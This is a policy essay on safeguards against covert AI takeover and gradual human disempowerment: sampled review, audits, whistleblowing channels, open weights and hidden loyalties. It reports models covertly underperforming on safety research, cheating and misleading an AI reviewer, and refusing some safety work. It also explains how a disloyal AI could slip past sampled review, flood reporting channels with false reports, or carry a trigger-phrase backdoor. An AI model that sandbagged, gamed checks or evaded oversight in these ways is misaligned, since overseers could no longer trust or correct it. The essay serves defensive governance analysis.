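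The reviewers could instead examine a random sample of 500 decisions each day after they take effect, with 19 minutes for each. If 4% of decisions are wrong and the reviewers recognise every error they see, they will find about 20 a day. From one day's sample, the office could estimate its error rate at between 2.3% and 5.7%. After a five-day week, the range would narrow to between 3.2% and 4.8%. A slow decline in quality would show up in these figures within weeks.

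A single act of sabotage, however, has only a 5% chance of landing in the sample. The odds improve if the AI has to act many times, but not by much if each act looks defensible:

| Harmful decisions | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance of detection if reviewers recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 51% | 7% |
| 59 | 95% | 26% |
| 150 | More than 99.9% | 53% |

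An AI that wanted control of the office might need only one decision, such as a change to who can authorise payments. So the office should sort decisions by the harm they could do. If 50 of the day's decisions could do lasting harm, reviewers could spend an hour on each before it takes effect and still have 6,600 minutes, enough to sample about 340 of the others at 19 minutes each. A fixed rule has to select the 50, for example by the sum of money or the type of permission involved, because a disloyal AI could label its sabotage as routine if it made the selection.

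Requiring human approval in advance is best suited to preventing covert takeover, if it is limited to the few decisions that could shift control or do permanent damage. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards and reversing the bad ones suits structural disempowerment and ordinary error, which involve many cases and usually leave time to correct them. Sampling is a poor defence against a rare, deliberate act.

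Limits on what people delegate to AI can protect against both covert takeover and structural disempowerment. Reserving some ordinary cases for people keeps them able to judge the rest, which protects against disempowerment, though Kulveit and colleagues see such limits mostly as stopgaps. Reserving the launch of nuclear weapons for people keeps a catastrophic power away from a disloyal system, but whoever holds that power still needs information that the system can't falsify. A law that only requires a human in the loop could easily lead an office to approve everything in 58 seconds, which protects against neither danger.

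### How a veto wears away

A veto over AI decisions may become less effective over time, because people lose skills they don't use. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. A few months after its introduction, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Still, a fall of about a fifth within months suggests that organisations can't assume their staff will remain able to take over when the AI fails.

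The staff may not notice the loss. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a finding that fluent AI help can make people feel they understand a subject well when they have learned the least about it. People in that position would review AI decisions poorly while feeling confident in their judgment.

Pressure to keep up also wears a veto away. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. The target counted only finished changes, so nothing in it rewarded careful review. Rivals without vetoes would add to the pressure. In war it could be overwhelming: if one army's drones fire as soon as they detect a target and the other's wait 20 seconds for an operator, the second army will be tempted to remove the operator. (Slow approval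 can also delay useful work, including safety research that AI carries out.)

The best argument for legal mandates, despite Green's criticism, is that a rule binding all competitors removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, even if it can't make anyone careful. For the same reason, the Geneva talks matter more than any one country's promise to keep its human operators.

The loss also reinforces itself, since each bypass makes the next one look sensible. Subramanyam Sahoo argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that once people's competence falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than an institution will ever choose to spend. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Ways to contest decisions, and rules that reserve some attention for high-impact problems, delay that point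 to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it.

These figures depend on the rates Sahoo assumed in his model. In a simpler model, an office starts with a skill level of 100 and loses 6% of its remaining skill every year, and its staff can no longer judge the AI's work once their skill falls below 40. Without practice, they reach that level in about 15 years. If practice restores 2 points a year, they reach it in about 37 years. If it restores 3 points a year, they never reach it, because losses and gains balance at 50. Practice that only delays failure at one assumed rate can therefore prevent it at a slightly higher one. Sahoo's account of the mechanism is plausible, but his conclusion that ordinary safeguards must eventually fail needs measured rates of skill loss, which the simulations can't supply.

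### Keeping people able to refuse

The simplest remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this makes them rely less on bad advice. Requiring the AI to explain itself is less dependable, because explanations can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Deciding first takes too long for 10,000 cases a day, but the benefits office could do it for its sample of 500.

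Planted errors also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers who know that one draft in 100 contains a deliberate fault have a reason to keep looking. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. For software companies, He and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads any more.

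Research on airline pilots gives some guidance on drills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position or recognising that an instrument had failed. An office drill should therefore have people reach decisions from raw files, not just practise switching off the AI and opening the old forms, because decision-making is the skill most likely to have faded.

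Rotation spreads this practice over the whole staff. The evidence for it is less direct, but the time it takes is easy to estimate. If each of the 20 reviewers spends a tenth of the year deciding cases without AI, two of them are doing so at any time. At an hour a case, they complete 16 a day, or about 4,000 in a year of 250 working days. This takes 10% of the office's review time, but it keeps all the reviewers in practice and produces a large set of human decisions to compare with the AI's.

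A veto over the whole system also requires people who can take over its work. Making all 10,000 daily decisions by hand, at an hour each, would take 1,250 people, so a manager with a staff of 20 could not credibly threaten to switch the AI off. But perhaps only 200 of those decisions are urgent, such as emergency payments to people with no money for food. Twenty-five trained people could handle those while the other decisions waited. By paying five more salaries, the office could turn off an AI it had begun to distrust, at least for a few days.

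Those salaries will look wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong. Sahoo accepts that waste because it keeps people able to govern. He proposes constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority can change, and a requirement that people always deliberate on certain high-impact decisions themselves. A benefits office can't amend a constitution, but its legislature could fund the fallback team separately and require the office to work without its AI on a few unannounced days each year. If managers kept asking to postpone those days, the legislature would have good reason to suspect that the office could no longer work without its AI.

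## Where measures against one danger worsen the other

Some safeguards against disempowerment make a covert AI takeover harder to prevent. Breaking up a dominant AI company gives customers a choice, but it also increases the number of developers that could release a scheming model. Publishing a model's weights frees users from its developer, but nobody can contain the model afterwards. Some of these conflicts would remain under any design, while others arise from choices that people could make differently, such as whom an AI's overseers answer to. Not every safeguard creates such a conflict. A few unannounced days without AI, for example, cost a benefits office some money but don't help a disloyal AI.

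### More developers, more chances of a scheming model

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of releasing a scheming model, the chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% for one developer, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Containment has to work at every developer, so each new one is another place where it can fail. The 5% might not stay fixed either. If competition led developers to shorten their tests and the chance rose to 8% each, the figure for ten developers would be 57%.

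It is doubtful, though, that different developers' models would fail independently. Developers train on much the same text, reward their models in similar ways and run many of the same tests. Some also learn from their rivals' models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A flaw in anything the developers share could affect all their models at once. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that AI systems that do research may make similar errors because they have the same weights, data and training.

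The table shows what happens if there is a 2% chance of a flaw that affects every developer, and the rest of each developer's 5% comes from its own mistakes.

| Developers | At least one schemes, if independent | At least one schemes, with a common flaw | All scheme, if independent | All scheme, with a common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% | 0.00003% | 2% |
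| 10 | 40% | 28% | Practically zero | 2% |

A flaw shared by all the models makes it less likely that any scheming model is released, but much more likely that every released model is scheming. An agency that compared drafts from two suppliers' AIs might then find nothing wrong, because both AIs could have the same aim.

If a single developer dominates, only one company's model has to be kept from scheming. But if that model does scheme, it is already in use in every ministry, bank and hospital, and nobody has a rival model to compare it with. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of producing a scheming model, then on average 5% of customers end up with one, whether there is one developer or ten of equal size. With one developer, there is a 5% chance that all customers do. With ten, there is a 40% chance that some do, usually a tenth of them, and only about a 0.006% chance that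 half or more do.

Whether it is safer to have one AI developer or ten depends on how many institutions a scheming model must be in before it can take control. If one is enough, perhaps because the model can break into other companies' systems, ten developers are far more dangerous than one. If the model needs to be in most institutions, ten developers are safer, unless they share a flaw. A dominant developer is also dangerous even if its AI isn't scheming, since its managers could use an obedient AI to gain power over everyone else.

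The conflict mainly concerns companies that train the most capable models. If twenty firms adapted one well-tested model without receiving its weights, customers would have a choice without twenty separate training runs. However, each adaptation could introduce its own faults.

Developers of the most capable models could also agree on a pace, so that none has to shorten its tests to keep up. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for such pacing. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but no chief executives. Competition law normally forbids rivals to hold back a product together, so governments would have to authorise such an agreement. They would also have to make sure it didn't shut out newcomers. No design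 removes the conflict entirely, because every additional company that trains top models adds some risk as long as containment can fail.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices, changes its terms or goes bankrupt, which is strong protection against the developer's private power. But AI control depends on being able to monitor a model, restrict it and switch it off, and a developer can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. If researchers discovered a hidden aim in the model six months after release, they could warn users but couldn't recall the copies already downloaded.

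Open weights may make the discovery of a model's hidden aim more likely, since outside researchers can examine the model's internal activity. But the teams that found the planted aim in Anthropic's blind audit also had the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

The dispute over open weights intensified on 20 November 2026, when the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to these models. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked.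 Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. They used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. All three companies briefed the lawmakers, so this is good evidence that large firms have adopted the models. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is plausible because hidden aims are hard to detect, but it applies to American models too.

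The comparison with Huawei is weaker when it comes to removal. A carrier has to send crews to replace equipment, whereas a company that has kept its AI model separate from the rest of its software might replace the model within weeks. Replacement would take longer if the company had retrained the model on its own data and built its procedures around it. A downloaded copy also doesn't make a company depend on the Chinese developer as a subscription would, though the company still depends on the developer for the next version. The chairmen say that China has begun to make money from the dependence it created.

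One of the chairmen's main recommendations is to build an American alternative. Congress had already advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). American models might ease the worry about China, but they would be just as impossible to recall, and criminals and foreign armies could download them too. The chairmen also want to know which models organisations are running. This would help more with recall, because officials could at least warn a faulty model's users and ask them to stop using it.

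Some safeguards carry over to every copy of a model's weights. For example, a developer can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. But a model that programs well may still work out how to attack software, and anyone with the weights can train it on the missing material. Filtering the data this way might stop an amateur but would only delay a well-funded group.

A developer can filter out only the dangers it has thought of. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), writing in *AI #197* in a week when the US government warned of new advances in code-breaking, argued that AI will gain abilities that people did not consider in advance. He thinks some could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to repair software before open models can threaten it. If the repairs take six months, a nine-month lead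 is long enough, but a four-month lead leaves the software exposed for two months.

Developers could publish a model's weights only after stronger closed models had been in use long enough for people to learn what those models can do and prepare for it. The public would always get an older model, so people would have less protection against the owners of the newest one. A delay makes mistakes less likely, but part of the conflict is inherent because a published model cannot be recalled.

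### Asking a supervised AI how to reform its supervisor

Greenblatt expects people to ask AI how to keep their power. Kulveit replied by imagining a citizen who does this. The AI politely agrees that the country is heading for disempowerment and that the government needs massive reform. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and the AI works inside a control scheme with many government-aligned overseers, so it offers some mental health advice instead.

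AI control is difficult here because a disloyal AI that stirs up opposition to the authorities can look much like a loyal AI that is helping citizens organise. In both cases a monitor would see plans to change who holds power, messages to many people and perhaps a request for secrecy. An overseer who fears a takeover has good reason to block all such activity, even if most of it is harmless.

The severity of this problem depends on the law and on whom the overseers answer to. In a democracy, people can reform a government by campaigning, suing or standing for office, and an AI could help with all of these without breaking any rules. Kulveit's example is more worrying where organised opposition is a crime or the government has started to redefine it as one. Private overseers have interests too. An AI company's security staff might care about a campaign to break up the company, even if they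 don't care who wins a local election.

Kulveit offered a thought experiment, not evidence that supervision has silenced an AI in this way. Researchers could test for this effect by asking a model how to reform a water board, a national ministry and the company that made the model. In half of the trials, they could tell the model that the institution would read its answers. If the advice was vaguer in those trials, supervision would be the likely cause.

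Citizens could keep their questions from being monitored by running a small model on their own computers. Such a model would need little containment because it would be too weak to take over anything. A participant in the discussion of *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* objected that it would also negotiate poorly against a government's stronger models. That is true, but it could still explain how to challenge a decision or collect signatures for a referendum.

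Institutions could afford stronger safeguards. Schneier on Security suggests that we may prefer a legislator who drafts bills with a trustworthy AI under his exclusive control to one who relies on lobbyists controlled by a corporate patron. Exclusive control would leave a powerful AI without outside containment, but a legislature could hire its own monitoring staff, who wouldn't report to any ministry. Courts, trade unions and opposition parties could do the same, or jointly pay for an independent monitoring service.

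The monitors could automatically block certain actions, such as copying the model or changing who can authorise payments, and leave political advice alone. An AI could still do harm through advice, for instance by steering leaders towards decisions that serve its own aims. The legislature's own staff could check a sample of the advice for this without passing it to the government. The conflict therefore arises mostly when an AI's overseers answer to the institution that its users want to change.

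### Better evidence of loyalty, fewer people involved

An organisation that distrusts its AI has a reason to keep people who can check its work. Better tests and better-behaved models weaken that reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to shrink as AI replaces human labour and thought, and organisations will replace people faster if they trust the AI.

Developers already present alignment as a reason to delegate. In its launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model its best-aligned and tells users they can therefore delegate tasks to it with more confidence. According to OpenAI, when a user doesn't answer Astra's questions, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. This is a reasonable way to save people's time, but it leaves the model to judge which decisions are consequential. The announcement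 also shows how little evidence of loyalty a company may need before it encourages delegation, since OpenAI itself reported that the same model covertly underperformed on safety research tasks.

Trust can also fall. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that most feedback on a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was negative. He considers it highly intelligent but bad at working out what users want, and says it seems "pretty misaligned". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make upcoming models nicer to work with. If users delegate less to a model that visibly misunderstands them, they will probably delegate more once OpenAI has fixed the problem, even if no one has learned more about whether the model has hidden aims. However, a launch announcement and a commentator's impressions are weak evidence, because neither measures how much more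 people delegate after a given improvement in safety.

The extra delegation can cancel out the improvement. Suppose an agency's AI has a 10% chance of being disloyal, and people properly check half of its decisions. A rough measure of exposure is the chance of disloyalty times the unchecked share, or 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. After new tests, the managers believe the chance is only 1% and cut checking to 5% of decisions.

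| True chance of disloyalty after the new tests | Share of decisions unchecked | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.0095 |
| 3% | 95% | 0.0285 |
| 6% | 95% | 0.057 |

If the managers are right, their exposure to a disloyal AI falls by about four-fifths even though they check much less. But if the true chance of disloyalty is 6%, the agency is in more danger than before the tests, although the AI is more likely to be loyal than the managers first thought. Every row of the table also shows the agency losing most of its practice in judging cases, even when the managers are right.

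Davidson would welcome some of this delegation, because he expects an aligned AI to make better decisions than people do. That is a good reason to give the AI more work, but the agency may still need people who could take the work back.

Evidence that an AI is reliable inherently gives an agency a reason to rely on it, but how much competence the agency loses depends on the rules for delegating work to the AI. The legislature could require two approvals before an AI receives more authority, one based on evidence about the AI and the other on whether staff could still do the work without it. Managers who wanted to delegate more would then have to keep their staff in practice first, even if the AI had excellent test results.

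### Human approval and AI-run safety research

If people must approve each step of safety research, the research might finish too late to make the next generation of AI safe. But if they let AI systems do the research without approval, they might rely on results containing mistakes that nobody has noticed, and might eventually have no researchers who could notice them.

The case for speed is strongest where researchers can measure success. Chen and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open-weight models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. These five proposed training methods, wrote each one up as a short paper, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. A separate program scored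 the trained models and rejected methods that damaged their general abilities.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

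The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But human guidance didn't seem to help much either. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

In another experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the model it trained reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Developers hope to use existing AIs in a similar way to help align more capable successors.

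Requiring a person to approve every method would have made this work much slower. At an hour per method, reviewing 150 methods would take almost four working weeks, while the agents' search took at most two days. Chen and colleagues already worry that alignment research will advance more slowly than AI capabilities, because harder failures may appear only in tasks that last for days and provide little feedback.

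They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plans. None of the winning methods came from cheating. This low rate may not hold on harder problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible. Nobody knows yet whether some alignment problems are impossible for the agents that will work on them.

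Deliberate sabotage seems less of a problem so far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotaged safety research, though two of the models often refused to do some of the work. The tested models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra has covertly underperformed, so their successors may not behave as well.

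Approval matters more when nobody can score the work automatically, such as when a company must decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such judgements. An AI wrote safety research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

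The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, while another researcher would do so in an estimated 77%. Each model's result is uncertain by about ten points because there were so few pairs. Almost all models scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, even though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could match researchers, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions.

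These results give only limited support for human approval. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the preferences were clear. One person's approval of an ordinary proposal may therefore not mean much. The benchmark also uses the researchers' preferences as the right answers, although nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

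Models also have trouble writing good proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The models chose the right topics but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper, which is evidence against the models having found opportunities that people missed.

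Human approval doesn't establish that research is correct, either. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that training an AI on people's ratings removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it.

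Reviewers can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.01%. But they might all rely on one assumption about how models behave. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, making all ten papers worthless, the chance of scheming is about 2%, nearly 200 times higher. A person who approved the papers one at a time would have no reason to notice the shared assumption.

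Developers can reduce the conflict by changing what people approve. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes that AI take over tasks with a measurable score, while researchers decide what to measure and why, work out how AI might cause harm, and interpret surprising results. In Chen and colleagues' study, people would approve the benchmarks before the agents start and the winning method before anyone uses it. If they spent 20 hours on the benchmarks and 10 on the winning method, they would need 30 hours instead of 150. They could use some of the saved time to look for assumptions that several results share. The study of TASTE also suggests that people should discuss important approvals in pairs.

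For measurable tasks, the conflict comes largely from the rule that a person must approve every step. For judgements that nobody can score, the conflict will last at least until someone can show that AI systems judge as well as people do. It could get worse if people stop learning how to judge. Chen and colleagues' human participants had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and had all written a paper on at least one of the failures. If agents take over the routine experiments, companies will need to give new researchers another way to gain that experience before asking them to approve anything.

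## Measures that work against both dangers

Some safeguards might work against both covert takeover and structural disempowerment. Such a measure must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, whether by a scheming AI or by a person with an obedient AI, and it must still work after ten years of ordinary neglect.

A safety measure can fail because an opponent disables it or because people neglect it. A burglar might cut an alarm's cable from outside the house, or its battery might run down without anyone noticing. Almost no measure survives neglect forever, so a fair standard is that people find out it has stopped working while they can still repair it, just as a beep alerts them to an alarm's low battery.

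### Outside audits

Outside auditors can find faults that a developer has missed, but a single audit does not establish that the faults were fixed. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI internally, and METR reported vulnerabilities in it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting the system in use, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

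GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues for auditors who work inside a developer continuously. Outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. The auditors would examine how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. GovAI's researchers also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would help against neglect because readers would notice a missing report.

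OpenAI has started a limited version. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, and whether training encourages this. They will also check whether such attempts occur when OpenAI uses models internally and whether the models' reasoning would reveal them. These questions closely match Greenblatt's account of how a takeover could begin inside a developer.

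The arrangement is weaker if the opponent is the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week visit beginning in early December:

- OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions.
- Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models.
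- The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings.

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. That makes it harder for OpenAI to obstruct the audit quietly, though the public will still learn nothing directly about the internal models, where a takeover would probably start. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also chose the four areas it wants assessors to work on and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. Such a period is common in computer security and sensible here, but choosing the areas lets OpenAI leave out awkward ones.

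Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

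Who chooses the interviewees may matter more than how many there are. Suppose 20 of a company's 400 researchers know about a serious problem, and auditors may interview 40 people. If the auditors choose at random, they have about an 88% chance of interviewing at least one who knows. If managers choose and want to hide the problem, the chance could be zero.

These assessments are unlikely to reveal much about structural disempowerment outside AI companies, because they examine models and not the ministries and hospitals that use them. Inside an AI company, though, auditors could test for both dangers at once by planting faults in code that staff are supposed to review. This would show whether people still check the AI's work and whether a disloyal AI could get something past them.

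### The White House deadlines

Audits are now part of a voluntary agreement with the US government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to refer broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

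The accord had no dates until 3 December, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team |
| December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
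| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee review compliance |

According to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a reasonable response to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. However, Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the existing deadline by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, even if the auditor saw very little afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that OpenAI's pilot satisfies the accord, although the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

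Internal teams are especially vulnerable to neglect. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in 2024 to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, but later disbanded it and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes another reorganisation. Neither change proves that OpenAI does less safety work, since the people involved may still do it well in their new teams. But outsiders can no longer check whether one team has enough people.

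A stronger version of the accord would require companies to announce any cut to their monitoring teams within a week and would set a minimum for what auditors can see. This would offer some protection against companies that deliberately evade their commitments as well as those that forget them. The current version mainly gives journalists and legislators a list of promises to check in January.

### Channels for staff to report concerns

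Employees are at a company every day, unlike visiting auditors, and may see what it leaves out of its documents. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

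Part of the dispute concerns METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators on that investigation. He said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

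EconoTimes also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly considered the app unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not publicly described the information or conduct at issue, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

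The case shows a weakness in OpenAI's arrangements whichever side is right. An AI company has secrets to protect, and an employee who could send anything to anyone by calling it a safety concern would be a security risk. But if the company alone decides which contact with an auditor is legitimate, cautious employees will say less than they could. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had already had this effect.

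The new assessments have the same problem. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. An employee worried about a manager would probably not come forward on those terms. A protected channel would instead let employees report to a named outside body, and if the company dismissed someone who had used the channel, it would have to prove that the reason was unrelated.

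The law would also have to define which reports it protects, so that employees know before reporting whether they are covered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework whose whistleblower provisions depend on the undefined term "severe risk". It cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

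A reporting channel also needs people who see problems and are willing to report them. The table shows the chance that at least one person reports a problem if each person who sees it decides independently whether to do so.

| People who see the problem | Each has a 10% chance of reporting | Each has a 5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |

In this example, fear halves each person's willingness to report a problem, but that hardly matters while 50 people can see it. Automation does more damage by cutting that number to five. So a good whistleblowing law could gradually stop working, even if nobody weakens it, as AI agents replace most of the people it protects.

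A scheming AI could also attack the reporting channel directly. If it reads the company's email to help with security, it may detect who suspects it before anyone else does. It could hide a true report among hundreds of plausible false ones. Staff should be able to report in person or through a system that the company's AI can't read. The outside body should send a test report every few months to check that somebody answers.

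### Public records of AI decisions

A public record could list the decisions an agency has given to AI, the model it uses and the official who can reverse the result. Citizens would then know whom to hold responsible, and a legislature could see how quickly agencies were handing decisions to AI.

A record that lists only formal roles would do little to reveal neglect. The entry "The AI drafts and an official decides" could remain accurate for ten years even if officials stopped reading the drafts. The agency would also have to publish how long officials spend on a case, what share of planted errors they catch, and when they last worked without the AI. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 20%, anyone could see that the official's role had changed.

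A disloyal AI would leave its real influence out of any record it compiled. A separate body could check the agency's entries against payment systems and lists of computer permissions, which show who was able to do what. This check would still miss an AI that only gave advice, even if officials always followed it.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI labour may be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely. A complete record of ten million decisions would satisfy a transparency law, but no citizen could read it. It seems better to publish a short list of the powers an AI holds and let outside auditors check a sample of its decisions.

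### Checks for hidden loyalties

An AI may secretly pursue its own aims or those of a person, such as an executive who has trained the company's model to favour him. Investigators could look for either in much the same places, but the evidence would differ. Someone who gives a model a hidden loyalty has to change its training, which may leave traces such as edited data, an unusual instruction or a late-night login. An aim that emerges by accident during training leaves no such traces, because nobody put it there.

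Testing the model's behaviour may not be enough against either danger. Suppose an executive trains a model to obey him only after he types a secret phrase of four words, each taken from a list of 10,000. That allows 10¹⁶ phrases, so testers who tried a billion of them would have a one in ten million chance of finding the right one. Preventing such a secret loyalty is more promising than looking for it after training. A developer could require two people from different teams to approve every change to training. It could also keep logs that neither of them can edit and let outside auditors inspect the data.

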